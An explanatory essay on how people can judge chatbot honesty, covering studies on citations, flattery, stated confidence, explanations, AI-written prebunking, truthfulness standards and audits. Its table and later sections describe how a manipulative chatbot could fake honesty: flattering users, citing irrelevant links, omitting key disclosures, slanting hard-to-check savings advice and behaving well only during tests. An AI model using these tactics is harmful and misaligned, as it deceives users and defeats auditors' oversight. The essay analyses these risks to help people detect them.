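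Students who used the consistently wrong chatbot noticed its errors but couldn't tell why it made them. On a seven-point scale, they rated honest mistakes (5.7) about as likely an explanation as instructions to mislead them (5.9). Either explanation is a good reason to rely on the chatbot less. But an honest system makes most of its mistakes on questions that are hard for it, so users can learn where to be careful, while a deceptive one can lie wherever lying would gain the most.

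We can learn less from these experiments about people who start out suspicious. Jones and colleagues found that reliance was generally high from the start and fell when people saw errors. Nobody in the first experiment had taken a lesson on manipulation, so it's unclear how many correct answers a wary user would need to see before relying on a chatbot.

### Signs of honesty that are hard to fake

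Signalling theory offers an account of how honest people can prove themselves to strangers who can't see their motives. The economist Michael Spence developed it in the 1970s to explain why employers value degrees. In this theory, a signal is informative if it is harder or more expensive to send for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. A shop that offers a ten-year guarantee on its kettles sends such a signal, because a shop with bad kettles would lose money on the same offer.

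A likelihood ratio expresses the same idea. If 90% of honest chatbots display a sign of honesty and only 10% of manipulative ones do, the ratio is 9 and the sign is useful. If manipulative chatbots can copy the sign without effort or penalty, they soon will, and the ratio will fall to 1. The table applies this to signs that chatbots could use.

| Sign of honesty | How a manipulative system could copy it | What would make copying harder |
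|---|---|---|
| Confident or warm tone | Write in the same tone | Probably nothing |
| Stated uncertainty | Admit doubt about unimportant points | Comparing its stated confidence with its results over many answers |
| Citations | Link to pages that don't support the claim | Quoting the passage, so that users can check it quickly |
| Disclosed instructions and sponsors | Leave out the important ones | Inspections, and penalties for false disclosures |
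| Outside audit | Behave well only during tests | Unannounced tests of the version the public uses |

A warm tone is the easiest signal to copy, and it persuades people. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. In the AI Watchdog experiment on alerts, Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that participants followed 77% of recommendations that came with flattery, the highest rate for any of the five manipulative patterns. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering replies. An honest chatbot can be friendly, but its friendliness isn't evidence that its advice is good.

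Stated uncertainty can be more useful. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which information about an AI's confidence or likely accuracy helped people decide when to follow it. If a chatbot says it is 70% sure of each of 100 answers, about 70 of them should be right. Its developer or an auditor can test this, but a user who sees only a few such answers can't.

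Citations raise people's trust in AI answers even when the citations are irrelevant. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions. Some answers came with one or five links, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Random links raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five links raised it no more than one.

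Participants checked the links for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%. They had less trust in the answers they checked, perhaps because they already had doubts or because they saw that the links were irrelevant. A manipulative system can therefore use false citations to gain trust with little risk that any one user will notice.

An AI can also seem to confirm its own advice. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI that assessed each car's photos and specifications separately. The researchers chose the cars so that its overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore revealed nothing about whether the advice was correct, but people treated it as proof:

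| When the two assessments agreed | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| People saw only the overall advice | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| People also saw both assessments | 80.0% | 25.0% |

Both assessments came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake. A chatbot that says it has double-checked its answer may gain undeserved trust in the same way.

Disclosure has had mixed results. In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, showing people a campaign chatbot's instructions halved its influence. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping study in which "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the effect of an AI's product promotion. The labels may have been too vague, since shoppers could tell from them that someone had paid but not how the payment changed the recommendation. A more useful disclosure, though one few companies would volunteer,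 would be "We earn £40 if you choose this account, and a similar one pays more interest."

Outside audits are the most promising of these signals in theory, because a manipulative company would have to fool experts repeatedly. But none of these experiments tested whether an audit makes people rely on AI more appropriately. Anyone can also copy an audit badge, so users would have to look the chatbot up on the auditor's own website.

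### Explanations that are easy to check

An honest system's answers hold up when users check them, an advantage that is harder for a dishonest system to copy. The honest system can use this advantage by making its answers easy to check.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they could gain from it. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked. In five studies with 731 people, participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in harder mazes, where checking the explanation took less effort than solving the maze, but not in easy ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations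 were easier to understand or when being right earned them more money.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice her landlord must give. If it quotes the clause in her 40-page contract and gives the page number, she can check the answer in a minute, but if it explains its answer in three confident paragraphs instead, she would have to read the whole contract. Easy checks also avoid a problem with cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in an earlier study, cognitive forcing reduced reliance on correct advice as well as wrong advice.

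A quotation can still mislead her if another clause changes its meaning. The chatbot could quote that clause too, but she would have to trust it not to leave anything out.

Many explanations describe the AI's reasoning without making the answer easier to check. In the used-car experiment, written explanations increased how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but didn't help them reject wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Decisions improved because the AI was usually right. The same explanations could have made decisions worse if the AI had been less accurate.

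In another experiment, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to correct advice than explanations without them, but also less likely to keep their own correct answers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more tended to say they relied on the AI less, while those who used its explanations more tended to say they relied on it more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that evidence and explanations play different roles.

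*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. The researchers predicted that users would then reject less good advice without a matching increase in how much bad advice they accepted. This could help cautious users, but a manipulative system could use the same method to talk someone out of a justified doubt. Offering doubtful users something they can check would be safer.

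### When AI delivers the training

AI can also teach people to resist falsehoods. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written lessons on 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. GPT-4o wrote articles refuting rumours about either non-citizens voting or errors in the voter rolls, such as dead people still being registered. About one participant in nine was assigned an article, and the others discussed the same kind of material with a chatbot. A control group got unrelated material, such as advice on planning when to vote.

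Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumours. After the election, 4,385 of them answered the questions again. The table shows the effect of the lessons on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Straight after the lesson | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the false rumours the lesson covered | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in other false election rumours | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

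The effects were small, but the fall in false beliefs lasted for at least a week. Articles reduced these beliefs about as much as chatbots did, though too few people got articles to rule out a modest difference. Any lasting gain in confidence would have been hard to detect, because Republicans became much more confident in the count after their candidate won.

People trusted the election more after a lesson on false claims, which is encouraging because blanket skepticism should have made them trust it less. But the rumours were all false, so someone who dismissed every allegation about elections would also have believed fewer rumours and trusted the count more. A better test would include a true report of a problem, such as a county that had mailed misprinted ballots.

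*Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, let people practise arguing back. Its system, MindFort, took 61 people through three kinds of training and one condition without training, all on health and nature topics. In one kind of training, a chatbot defended a false claim, such as that daily brushing harms tooth enamel, and pushed the user to find evidence against it. In the other two, people read an essay supporting the truth or wrote their own refutations. They then read a persuasive but false article and rated how sure they were of the truth on McGuire's 15-point scale.

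Their certainty fell by 0.50 points after the chatbot lesson, 1.62 after writing, 1.80 after reading and 2.18 with no training. In this comparison, the chatbot did significantly better than no training, but not significantly better than reading or writing. It beat both when Szabó and colleagues compared each person's results with that person's own result without training. But when they also allowed for differences between people and topics, they found no significant benefit from any method. The chatbot's advantage is therefore uncertain, and they tested it only minutes after each lesson.

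Rehearsing refutations could also make people resist sound arguments. One user of the MindFort chatbot learned that some toothpastes are abrasive, a fair objection to some kinds of brushing. The chatbot praised the research but added that regular brushing was still important. That was good advice, but a chatbot built to defend a belief would steer people back to it even if the belief were wrong. If one of McGuire's students had practised answering every objection to yearly chest X-rays, she might have found it harder to change her mind when doctors stopped recommending them.

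MindFort can't show whether teaching people to resist manipulation also makes them reject honest information, because every article that attacked a belief was false. Researchers could test this by giving half the users a false article after the lesson and the other half an accurate one with a good reason to revise the belief. If the lesson improved users' judgement, the first group would resist the false article and the second would still learn from the accurate one. The chatbot could also help users practise accepting good arguments by sometimes raising a sound objection and praising those who accept it.

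### Standards for truthful AI

Some researchers want society to set standards for what AI systems say, so that users don't have to judge each system on their own. The best-known proposal is *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues. It distinguishes honesty, which means saying what one believes, from truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements. Truthfulness is easier to test, because an evaluator can check whether a statement is true without knowing what the system believes or whether it believes anything.

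No system can be right about everything, so Evans and colleagues propose that AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, when the system could feasibly have detected this. Independent bodies could certify systems before release and rule on complaints afterwards.

Evans and colleagues also warn that whoever decides what counts as true could use the standard for censorship or propaganda. China's 2023 rules for generative AI, for example, call for providers to improve accuracy but also require content to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, a July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, which gives the government some influence over what those words mean.

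The European Union has mostly regulated deception rather than falsehood. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

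OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that describe how the companies want their models to behave, including that they should not deceive users. Outsiders can check the models' behavior against these standards. But a company can publish good standards and still fail to train a model that follows them.

Users can't check a system's honesty for themselves. They can't see how a company trained its chatbot, and Jones and colleagues found that people struggle to tell a lie from a mistake even when they know an answer was wrong. A cautious user might reasonably see no more reason to believe a certificate or a published rule than to believe the chatbot.

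A cautious user can check some of a chatbot's claims without having to judge whether it is honest. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's replies contain a lie and she checks a random 10% of them. Over 1,000 replies, she would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one lie. If thousands of users each checked a few claims and could report what they found, a company would have trouble hiding widespread deception.

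But this assumes that a check would expose the lie. A manipulative company would do better to slant advice that people can't easily check, such as where to keep their savings. Each recommendation might look reasonable, and no single user would see the pattern.

An auditor could detect slanted advice by asking a chatbot the same savings question hundreds of times, changing only which account earns the chatbot's owner a commission. If the recommendation changes with the commission, the advice is slanted, even if every sentence in it is true. Users would still have to trust the auditor, but other researchers could repeat the test if the auditor published its questions and results.
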